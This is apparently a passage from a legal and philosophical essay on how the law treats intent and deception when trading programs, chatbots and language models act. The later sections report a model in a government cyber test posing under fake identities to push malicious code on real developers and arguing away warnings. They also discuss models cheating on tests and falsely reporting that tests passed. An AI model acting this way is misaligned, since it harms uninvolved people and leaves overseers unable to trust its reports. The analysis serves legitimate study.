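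The time limit proves little, because an honest trader might not want an order to stay open for long. The other two rules are harder to explain. Someone who really wants to buy 50 contracts has no obvious reason to cancel the rest of his order as soon as another trader sells him the first few. And if a program cancels the large order once the small one on the opposite side has gone through, the large order was probably there to help the small one. Coscia said in an early interview under oath, "That's just how it was programmed." At his trial he said the aim was to reduce risk.

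The trading records fitted Park's account.

| Exchange | Share of small orders that traded | Share of large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

On the Chicago exchange, Coscia's small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. An exchange official testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. One study found that only 0.57 per cent of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

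A jury convicted Coscia, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in August 2017. It said that a lawful trader cancels only if something happens after he places the order, whereas Coscia never intended to trade on the large orders. His programs' cancellations also depended on later events, but the three rules together covered almost everything that could happen to a large order. The programs would cancel the order if nobody took it, and would cancel the rest if somebody took part of it. His intention was therefore hard to distinguish from an intention to cancel whatever happened.

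In *Coscia*, as in the ruling on ConverseNow's pizza calls, the intention behind thousands of individual acts came from a general plan. The plan was Coscia's, although Park wrote the code. The court in *Quoine* did not have to separate the two roles, because B2C2's programmer was also its director. If a firm buys a standard trading program, the programmer may know nothing about the markets where the firm will use it. Harsimar Dhanoa, one of the critics whom Cheong and Zou discuss, therefore argues that courts should focus on what the trading firm knew, particularly when it chose a widely available program. *Coscia* supports this, since the conviction was based on what Coscia, the customer, had asked for.

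### When nobody asked for a decoy

A learning program whose only goal is profit might learn to spoof without being programmed to. If placing and withdrawing large orders moved prices in its favour, it could produce the same trading records as Coscia's programs. But no programmer could testify that the trader had asked for a decoy, and there might be no cancellation rules that a jury could read. The records would show what the program did, but by themselves they would be much weaker evidence of what the trader intended.

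Such figures would be stronger evidence of intent once the trader had seen them. A trader who reads that 0.08 per cent of his large orders trade, understands why, and leaves the program running is in much the same position as one who asked for a program that places decoy orders. A trader who never looks has a better defence, which creates a bad incentive not to check a program that places hundreds of thousands of orders. A regulator could respond by imposing a separate duty to monitor trading programs, which it could enforce without proving that anyone intended to spoof.

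Like these two courts, the Law Commission starts by asking whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, not whether the AI system did. Its 2025 paper takes this approach whatever philosophers conclude about a system's own intentions. Besides the program that misled investors, the Commission imagines two competitors' AI agents agreeing on prices without either company knowing. The paper proposes no reforms, but says that if nobody is liable in such cases, the next question is whether that is acceptable.

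International work on contracts has gone further towards covering learning systems. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law. Countries can choose to enact the model law, which applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. A court would therefore not have to decide which kind it was dealing with before applying the law. One article covers who a system's actions are attributed to, and another covers unexpected actions.

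Cheong and Zou would rely on laws against unconscionable dealing instead of the law of mistake. They point to an Australian statute that covers a "system of conduct", which the country's High Court has applied to a business, and to an American rule that weighs unfairness in a contract's terms together with unfairness in how the parties made it. Looking at a firm's whole system seems promising for learning programs, because a court could examine how the firm chose, tested and supervised the program without having to find one person who foresaw a particular trade. This approach might not have changed the result in *Quoine*, where B2C2 had a sensible reason for its fallback price.

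Traders can also settle some of these questions in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted standard terms for businesses that let automated systems make their contracts. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute, with UNCITRAL's collaboration, and the Institute had not approved the draft of May 28, 2026. Such terms bind only those who agree to them. Quoine, for example, had drafted a clause for aberrant prices but failed to make it part of its contract with B2C2.

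## False statements by company chatbots: deception with no one who lied

Unlike a trading program's price for ether, a chatbot's answer can be false. A customer who relies on a false answer may lose money even though nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone or knew what the answer would be. Whether the customer can recover the money depends largely on which legal rule applies, because some rules against misleading people require a guilty state of mind and others do not.

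### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply, which invited people who had "already travelled" to claim the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions, applied within a week for a partial refund and did not get it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

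Moffatt brought a small claim before the British Columbia tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest, in his words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the argument remarkable. He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

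Rivers treated the chatbot's reply as text that the airline had published. He therefore did not need to find an employee whose knowledge he could attribute to the airline, the approach the Privy Council had taken in *Meridian*.

### Why carelessness is enough

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. None of these elements depends on what anyone intended. Good faith is no defence, because the complaint is that the company should have taken more care to be accurate.

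Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal member did not explain what the airline should have done differently, and Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the answer in advance. If so, the carelessness is easy to identify. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If a language model had composed the answer, a tribunal might have had to decide how much testing is enough, and a company that had tested thoroughly might win against a customer who had lost just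 as much as Moffatt.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial. That is fair, but the result seems right. Air Canada could have noticed that its chatbot and webpage conflicted, and it was better placed to do so than someone booking a flight on the day of a death.

The same reasoning would probably help the bank customer who lost a flat. Nobody lied to her, but a careful bank would have given the program that answered her access to information about the freeze on her account, or stopped it from answering such questions.

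### A deceptive practice without intent

American consumer protection law requires even less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, FTC (1983) explained how the agency interprets those words, and FTC (2016) restated the standard for deception in one sentence. It has three parts:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
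2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide.

The agency does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled. It also does not have to show carelessness, which Moffatt had to prove. The standard is a version of the effects test based on likely effects.

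Air Canada's chatbot gave an answer about refunds that would probably have met this standard if an American airline's chatbot had given it. The answer was misleading, and it mattered to people deciding whether to pay full price. If a company directs a statement mainly at a particular group, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's point of view. Here the group would be people arranging urgent travel after a death, who are unlikely to check the chatbot's answer against the airline's other pages.

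A rule of this kind need not require intent, because its main purpose is to stop misleading practices, and customers need protection from a false answer whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. Leaving out intent would be harder to justify if the penalty were prison.

Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers. In mid-October, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents about recent safety incidents. Neither an investigation nor a subpoena is a finding that a company deceived anyone. Since the inquiry concerns safety incidents, any resulting deception case might be about what the companies told customers about their products rather than false answers from the products themselves.

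### When somebody has to know

Moffatt would probably have lost a claim of fraud. Common-law fraud requires that whoever is responsible for a false statement knew it was false, did not believe it, or was reckless about its truth. There was no sign that anyone at Air Canada knew in November 2022 what the chatbot was telling bereaved passengers.

By February 8, 2023, an airline employee knew the chatbot's answer was wrong and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the airline had then left the answer unchanged, a passenger who relied on it in March would have had a stronger fraud claim than Moffatt, even though the chatbot's words were the same.

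Fault also matters in defamation law, at least in the United States. A public figure who sues there must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals generally must prove at least negligence.

The first prominent American ruling on a chatbot's output was *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the complaint. After more requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The actual complaint contained no such accusation. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that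 the claim was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI and lost for three reasons. Goldman explains them in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quoting the ruling at length. First, the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen several warnings about this, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than the model's training data.

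The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing ChatGPT when it knew the program would produce falsehoods. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and had not rebutted an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. For the same reasons, he could not prove actual malice. Finally, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

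The judge in *Walters* and the tribunal in *Moffatt* both considered negligence, but they treated missing evidence differently. The tribunal counted it against Air Canada that the airline gave no evidence about its chatbot, while the judge counted it against Walters that he gave none about publishers' standards. Part of the difference is justified, because an airline can check answers about refunds against its own policy, and OpenAI cannot check every sentence that ChatGPT might produce about every living person. But an outsider will struggle to prove what a careful AI developer does. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets the standard for its own industry, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not.

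The ruling on meaning is a poor guide to other cases, because Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, questions whether courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI and stop checking its answers. She thinks Walters might also have lost in England, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and Riehl, the only reader, did not believe the accusation.

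### Google's own statement

A German court took a very different approach a year later. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, a publishing house and a related company complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. In January 2026, someone had searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Ja" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies with which it had no connection, and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

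Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts generally hold a search engine responsible for the pages it finds only after someone has told it about an obvious violation of the law, because it cannot check the whole internet. The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the overview, which was Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

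The judges also noted that if Google was not responsible, the publisher might have no effective remedy, because it could not sue the websites for accusations they had never made. The CJEU had used a similar argument when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision.

Google replied that users know they should check what AI tells them, and can follow the links. The judges said that a false statement is not excused because users could check it, just as a newspaper is liable for a front page that misleads people who read no further. They added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links behind it. This is a good answer to any company that advertises its product as a source of information and then argues that nobody should believe it. The overview itself, unlike ChatGPT in Riehl's case, contained no warning that it might be unreliable.

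Nobody at Google had to know about the accusations or be at fault, because the publisher was asking for an injunction, an order to stop. The meaning of the overview depended on how a reasonable audience would understand it, not on anyone's intention.

The lack of a human speaker even counted against Google. German law strongly protects opinions, including unfounded ones, and the court classed some of the overview's accusations as opinions. But it gave Google's freedom of speech less weight because an algorithm had produced these opinions and they did not express anyone's conviction. Google could object that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement when assigning responsibility, but not fully as its own opinion when protecting speech. As in *Meridian*, the answer may be that attribution depends on the rule's purpose. An injunction is meant to reach whoever controls the source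 of the harm, while freedom of opinion mainly protects people who hold opinions.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability far from ordinary. The theory's practical effect is limited so far, because the injunction is interim and awards no damages, for which German law generally requires fault. The injunction forbids Google to repeat the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal and that it regarded the case as one about "specific and narrow errors".

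### Giving the company notice

American claimants who cannot prove that anyone knew about a false statement in advance can try notifying the company of it. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a claim over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault and of shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements.

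Both sides accepted for the moment that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Because Google is an organisation, he must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. The judge thought the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the right people at Google, who then did nothing. Nobody has proved this, and the letters were not before the court, but under Delaware law a claim need only have a conceivable chance of success at this stage.

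Google relied on *Walters*, but the judge answered that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of the warnings Riehl had seen. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement.

As his other evidence of malice, Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a program that, by his own account, constantly made things up about him. The judge called the theory sensational, a word Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but would not reject it before seeing evidence. The supposed admission seems almost worthless as evidence unless Google's records support it, because a program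 that can invent a criminal conviction could easily have invented the admission too.

The letters are more promising. In *Walters*, it was not enough that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make mistakes about anybody. A company that knows its program repeatedly invents crimes by one named person is closer to being reckless about the next accusation, even if it is new. Google might still answer that it tried to fix the problem and failed. A court would then have to decide whether a company must stop its program from discussing someone at all if it cannot stop the program from defaming him.

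The rules in these cases differ in what they require of the company and of the person who reads the false statement.

| Rule | What must be true of the company | Must a reader believe the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | It failed to take reasonable care | Yes, the claimant must have relied on it |
| FTC standard for deception | No intent or carelessness required | No, if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers |
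| Common-law fraud | Somebody responsible knew the statement was false or was reckless about it | Yes, the victim must have relied on it |
| American defamation of a public figure | The people responsible knew it was false or were reckless about it | Not in Delaware, though Riehl's disbelief counted against Walters in Georgia |
| German injunction, as in the Munich case | No fault required | No, the test is how a reasonable audience would understand it |

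### Lying to a machine

A customer can also give false information to a company's computer. Suppose a traveller falsely claims on an airline's website that a grandmother has died, and a program sells the traveller a ticket at the bereavement fare. The traveller has lied, but no employee believed the lie, because none saw it.

Until the Fraud Act 2006 came into force in January 2007, English prosecutors had difficulty charging someone who obtained a service by giving false information to a machine. The main fraud offences in the Theft Acts of 1968 and 1978 required the defendant to obtain something by deception. A judge had said in 1903 that to deceive someone is to induce them to believe that a false thing is true. The offences therefore depended on the victim's mental state, and a ticketing program was thought to have no beliefs. If a person used a stolen card to take money from a cash machine,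 prosecutors could charge theft, which does not require deception. They could not do the same for a flight, because only property can be stolen and a flight is a service.

Under the 2006 Act, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, in order to make a gain or cause a loss. The prosecution no longer has to prove that anybody believed the representation, so Parliament did not have to declare that machines can be deceived. That left some doubt about whether typing something into a computer counts as making a representation to anyone. Section 2(5) resolves this by covering representations submitted to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention".

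Germany kept its traditional fraud offence and added another. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires the offender to cause or maintain a mistaken belief in a person, who then parts with property. Section 263a, added in 1986, covers computer fraud. It requires the offender to influence the result of a data-processing operation, for example by entering false data or using data without authority, but nobody need hold a mistaken belief. Somebody must also suffer a financial loss, whereas under the English Act an attempt to cause one is enough. The traveller with the invented grandmother could be guilty in either country.

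The words "without authority" could make it a crime to break a bank's terms of use. German courts have narrowed them by imagining a human clerk in the machine's place and asking whether the defendant would have deceived the clerk. In 2001, the Federal Court of Justice considered people who use their own cards to withdraw more money than their accounts allow. It held that this was not computer fraud, because the imaginary clerk checks only what the cash machine checks. This applies the role test but defines the clerk's role narrowly, since a real clerk might also have considered whether the customer would pay the money back.

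Both countries removed the need for a mind on the victim's side but kept it on the offender's. This makes sense because a victim's false belief matters mainly because it is how a lie causes a loss, and a lie told to a program can cause the same loss without any belief. The offender's knowledge, by contrast, is a large part of the reason for punishing them. If the traveller had sent an AI agent to buy the ticket, and the agent had made up the dead grandmother without being asked, it would not matter under section 2(5) that only a computer received the lie, but the prosecution would still have to prove that a person had dishonestly made the false claim.

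## Language models that mislead: does deception need a mind?

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about refunds, but nothing suggested that it was trying to mislead anyone. In July 2026, a language model sent messages that are much harder to call a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring how well such models can attack computer networks, and asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public models have.

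In one run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route into the network. After the permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 chose another way in, a public software project that belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test. Posing as a human user, it submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the people who decide which changes to accept. After an outside developer warned them that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 created a second false identity and used it to vouch for the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which describes the run, quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

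*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one message to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious part again. The maintainers never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

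### Replaying the test

Language models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. Mythos 5's reasoning had referred to the maintainers as "personas", meaning characters the testers had invented for the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". AISI and Anthropic then replayed the run many times without a real internet connection, and both published their results on October 23.

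Anthropic first restarted Mythos 5 from early points in the run. The model began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might come to harm. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when Anthropic edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum".

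In AISI's own report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During a long task, the model relies on a summary of its work so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model carry on, and in others they stopped it and asked what it thought of the situation.

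With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Timing may explain why similar warnings reduced attacks from 83 to 13 per cent in Anthropic's experiment but had no effect in AISI's. Anthropic put the warning into the model's own reasoning at an early stage, whereas AISI put it into a summary when the attack was about to begin. If Anthropic is right about momentum, a warning that late should have much less effect.

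AISI also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, and examined its reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the dates were in 2026, so the whole environment must be artificial, but it was 2026. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that AISI listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" because the errors favoured whatever would let the model continue its task.

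### What the word "dishonesty" adds

In this episode, a program sent false messages, and someone who believed them might have accepted dangerous code. Calling this "dishonesty" adds the claim that the program had the truth available and made the false statements to get something.

The false identities support that claim. A model could mistake a real developer for an invented one, but it is hard to think of a mistake that would lead it to recommend its own code under another name. The messages also changed as people objected, as one would expect if they were meant to get the code approved. Ascribing to Mythos 5 a goal of misleading the maintainers explains a good deal, whereas ascribing such a goal to the bank's program explained nothing in the invented case of the customer whose savings were frozen. Mythos 5 therefore had at least a functional intention to mislead the maintainers.

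The "personas" complicate this, because if Mythos 5 represented the maintainers as part of the exercise, its messages might be more like bluffs in poker, where the players have agreed to bluffing. AISI's replays weaken this defence, because Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. But a model that gives the right answer to a direct question may not use that information during a long task, just as a driver who knows the speed limit can still speed without thinking about it.

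The written reasoning suggests that something like this often happened. Models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. "Dishonesty" therefore fits the false identities better than it fits the claim that the maintainers were simulated, which looks more like recklessness about whether they were real people.

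### A test that did not pass

A simpler invented case helps to compare definitions of deception. A programmer asks a language model to repair some code and run a test on it. The model replies that the test passed, when in fact it failed. There are three possible explanations:

- **Mistake.** The model read the result of an earlier run, in which the test had passed.
- **Flattery.** The programmer had written that he was sure the repair would work, and the model's training had rewarded it for agreeing with people.
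- **Finishing the task.** The model saw that the test had failed, could not repair the code, and reported success so that the programmer would accept the work.

Real models do something like the last of these. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that AISI had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

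The traditional definition, which is the usual form of the mental-state test, comes from philosophical work on human beings. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, quotes the philosopher James Mahon's version, in which to deceive someone is to "intentionally cause" them "to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, the model that made a mistake did not deceive anyone, because it did not believe that the test had failed. The model that wanted to finish the task did, if a language model can have beliefs and intentions at all. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, so several authors have tried to define deception without assuming so.

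### Definitions that do without beliefs

Park and colleagues (2024) define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes a model that misreads one result. A model that regularly and falsely reports success to please people would count, whatever is going on inside it.

Christian Tarsney (2025) goes further and drops the requirement of a goal. He counts a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold under "semi-ideal conditions", with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The programmer would not have believed that the test passed if he had seen the results, so the model's report is deceptive under all three explanations. American consumer protection law uses a similar standard, which also requires no intent.

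Leonard Dung (2025) still requires a deceiver to have goals, but his definition of a goal is undemanding. On his minimal condition, an entity is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, by behaviour that occurs because those false beliefs serve its goals. For Dung, a system has a goal if ascribing one to it helps us explain or predict what it does, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. A model that flatters a programmer can meet this condition if his false belief that he was right leads him to give the model better ratings.

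After setting out the minimal condition, Dung compares systems along several dimensions, including how skilfully they deceive, how much they know about their circumstances, and whether they represent things explicitly. An insect that looks like a twig and a model that invents a false identity might both meet the minimal condition, but they would differ greatly on these dimensions.

### The seahorse emoji

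Thormann argues that definitions of this kind cannot reliably separate deception from error. In one of his examples, people in many online discussions claim that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists. A language model trained on those discussions represents the claim as true. When a user asks about the emoji, the model outputs the claim that it exists. When the user doubts this, the model supplies a link to one of the discussions, and the user is convinced.

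The model has caused a false belief. If we ascribe to it the goal of satisfying the user, the belief serves that goal, so the case meets both Tarsney's definition and Dung's condition. But the model passed on what it represented as true, and most people would call that an honest mistake. The same could happen in the failed-test case if the programmer had doubts and the model quoted the earlier run's result to reassure him.

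Tarsney and Dung disagree less than it seems, because Tarsney defines deceptive statements, Dung defines a minimal capacity to deceive, and neither defines strategic deception. Dung also accepts that if a system has beliefs, whether it deceives depends more on those beliefs than on whether its behaviour serves its goals. Tarsney argues in defence that a system which can persuade voters or its own operators "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head".

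A programmer is equally misled whether a language model misreports results by mistake, out of flattery, or in order to finish its task, but the three cases call for different remedies. Giving the model a clearer record of the results would help with the mistake, and changing what its training rewards would help with flattery. These remedies may not be enough in the third case, because the model already has the correct result and may also misreport to whoever checks its work. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise the model therefore needs to know which case it is.

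### Deception in symbols

A formal definition can make the difference precise without assuming that the model is conscious. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offered one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Let p stand for "the test passed", and let B(M, p) mean that the model M believes p. M deceives the user U about p if three conditions hold:

1. M intentionally causes U to act as U does, for example by accepting the work.
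2. B(U, p), and p is false. The user believes that the test passed, and it did not.
3. Not B(M, p). The model does not believe that the test passed.

Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. M believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false. The model that misread the record believes that the test passed, because it would have reported a failure if it had seen one, so its mistake fails condition 3. A model that reports success whatever the result does not believe p in this sense, so it meets condition 3 whether it is flattering the user or trying to finish the task.

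Condition 1 separates those two. Roughly, M intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for M had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the programmer were certain to accept the work whatever the model wrote. A model whose only goal was to get the work accepted would then lose nothing by admitting the failure, so it intended acceptance when it reported success. A model that gains from agreement itself would still lose by disagreeing, so it did not intend acceptance.

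Thormann's definition is about the states inside a system, starting with simplified versions of belief and desire that he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. Together, these cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They count only if they exist because they were useful in training or because a designer put them there. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either a g-belief or a g-desire can change the behaviour.

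A table fails this test. One could say that it g-desires people to sit at it, but a change in that g-desire could not change what the table does. A thermostat passes, because its reading and its target temperature can each vary, and together they determine whether the heating comes on. Thormann accepts this result without concluding that a thermostat has a mind.

In the symbols used above, with B now standing for g-belief, D for g-desire and ¬p for "p is false", M strategically deceives U about p if:

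1. M's behaviour causes B(U, p), and p is false. Preventing U from reaching the true belief is also enough.
2. B(M, ¬p). M g-believes that the test failed.
3. The behaviour results from D(M, B(U, p)) together with M's g-belief that the behaviour will cause B(U, p). M g-desires that the user believe the test passed, and g-believes that its report will have this effect.

A thermostat cannot deceive anybody under this definition, because it doesn't represent what others believe. The definition excludes an opossum that plays dead by reflex for the same reason. It also excludes a language model's flattery if the model has merely learned that contradicting people leads to bad ratings. But the flattery might count as deception if the model adjusts it to what each user is likely to believe.

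The two formal definitions differ on a model that has no belief about whether the test passed because it never ran it. Ward's requires only that the model lack the belief that the test passed, while Thormann's requires a g-belief that it failed. Even under Thormann's definition, the report could deceive the programmer about whether the model ran the test, because the model may well g-believe that it did not.

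The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Mistake | Flattery | Finishing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahon | No | Only if the model knew of the failure and meant to mislead | Yes, if models have beliefs and intentions |
| Park and colleagues | No, if it happens once | Yes, if it is systematic | Yes, if it is systematic |
| Tarsney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dung | Sometimes, according to Thormann | Yes, if the false belief serves the model's goals | Yes |
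| Ward and colleagues | No | No, if the gain comes from agreement itself | Yes |
| Thormann | No | No, if it is a fixed habit | Yes, if the right internal states caused the report |

On most of these accounts, deception does not require consciousness, though Ward's and Thormann's do require something that functions as a belief and something that functions as an aim. This seems a reasonable middle position, because it explains why the mistake is different without depending on whether the model has experiences, which nobody knows how to check.

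### A score for intention

Most experiments on deception give a model a reason to deceive, either by instructing it to deceive or by training it to have a hidden goal. Wu, Du and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, 2026) tested whether models also deceive when asked an ordinary question. They gave 16 leading models what they call Contact Searching Questions and calculated two scores.

The Deceptive Intention Score measures how far a model's answers are biased towards a hidden objective. The Deceptive Behavior Score measures how inconsistent its stated answers are with its internal beliefs. For most of the models, the two scores rose together as the questions became harder. More capable models did not always score lower.

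It is doubtful whether the first score measures intention. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about whether one person can reach another through a chain of acquaintances, and the correct answer is yes for 50 of them and no for the other 50. The model wrongly says yes 30 times and wrongly says no 5 times, so it is clearly biased towards yes. It might be trying to make people think that a connection exists, but it might also have a habit of agreeing, or tend to miss gaps in long chains. Bias can exist without intention, as it does in bathroom scales that always show two kilograms too much.

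The second score is meant to help with this problem, because it is hard to call an answer a simple error if the model has the right information. But a student can get a long multiplication wrong and then do each step correctly when a teacher asks about the steps one at a time. The student's answers are inconsistent, but no one would say the student had lied. Harder questions would produce more inconsistencies of this kind, so ordinary failures of reasoning would also make the score rise with difficulty. They could also make the two scores rise together, since a model that loses track of a problem may fall back on its usual bias.

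The result about capability counts somewhat against this explanation, because better models should lose track less often. A more direct test would vary whether answering yes helps the model reach a goal. If the bias towards yes appeared only when it would help, and disappeared when the goal was out of reach, it would look much more like an intention. Both formal definitions suggest this kind of experiment.

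AISI's comparison of Mythos 5's answers with its behaviour has a similar weakness, and the wording of the question affected the results. AISI asked seven models whether an attack would harm a real person, and six frequently attacked in situations where they said it would. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But the evidence that Mythos 5 misled the maintainers also includes the false identities and the replies to objections, so it does not depend on this comparison.

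### Prediction and role play

Some critics think all these definitions give language models too much credit. A model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Bender and colleagues (2021) called such models "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns from their training data without understanding them. On this view, the model in the invented case may have reported success because accounts of programming work usually end with a passing test, and there is no further question about what the model wanted.

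This explains some false reports well and is a reason not to treat every one as a lie, but it is less convincing as a general argument. Describing how a model picks each token does not show that it has no goals, just as describing how neurons fire does not show that a person has no intentions. Goldstein and Lederman, and separately Cappelen and Dever, argue that beliefs and desires often explain a model's behavior better than its weights and predictions do. Goldstein and Lederman also acknowledge that models' unstable behavior fits poorly with settled beliefs.

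After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that such training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish, whether or not the evidence supports it. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lack detailed information about how the models were trained. If they are right, training could produce a tendency to make convenient false statements, even though every statement is still a string of predicted tokens.

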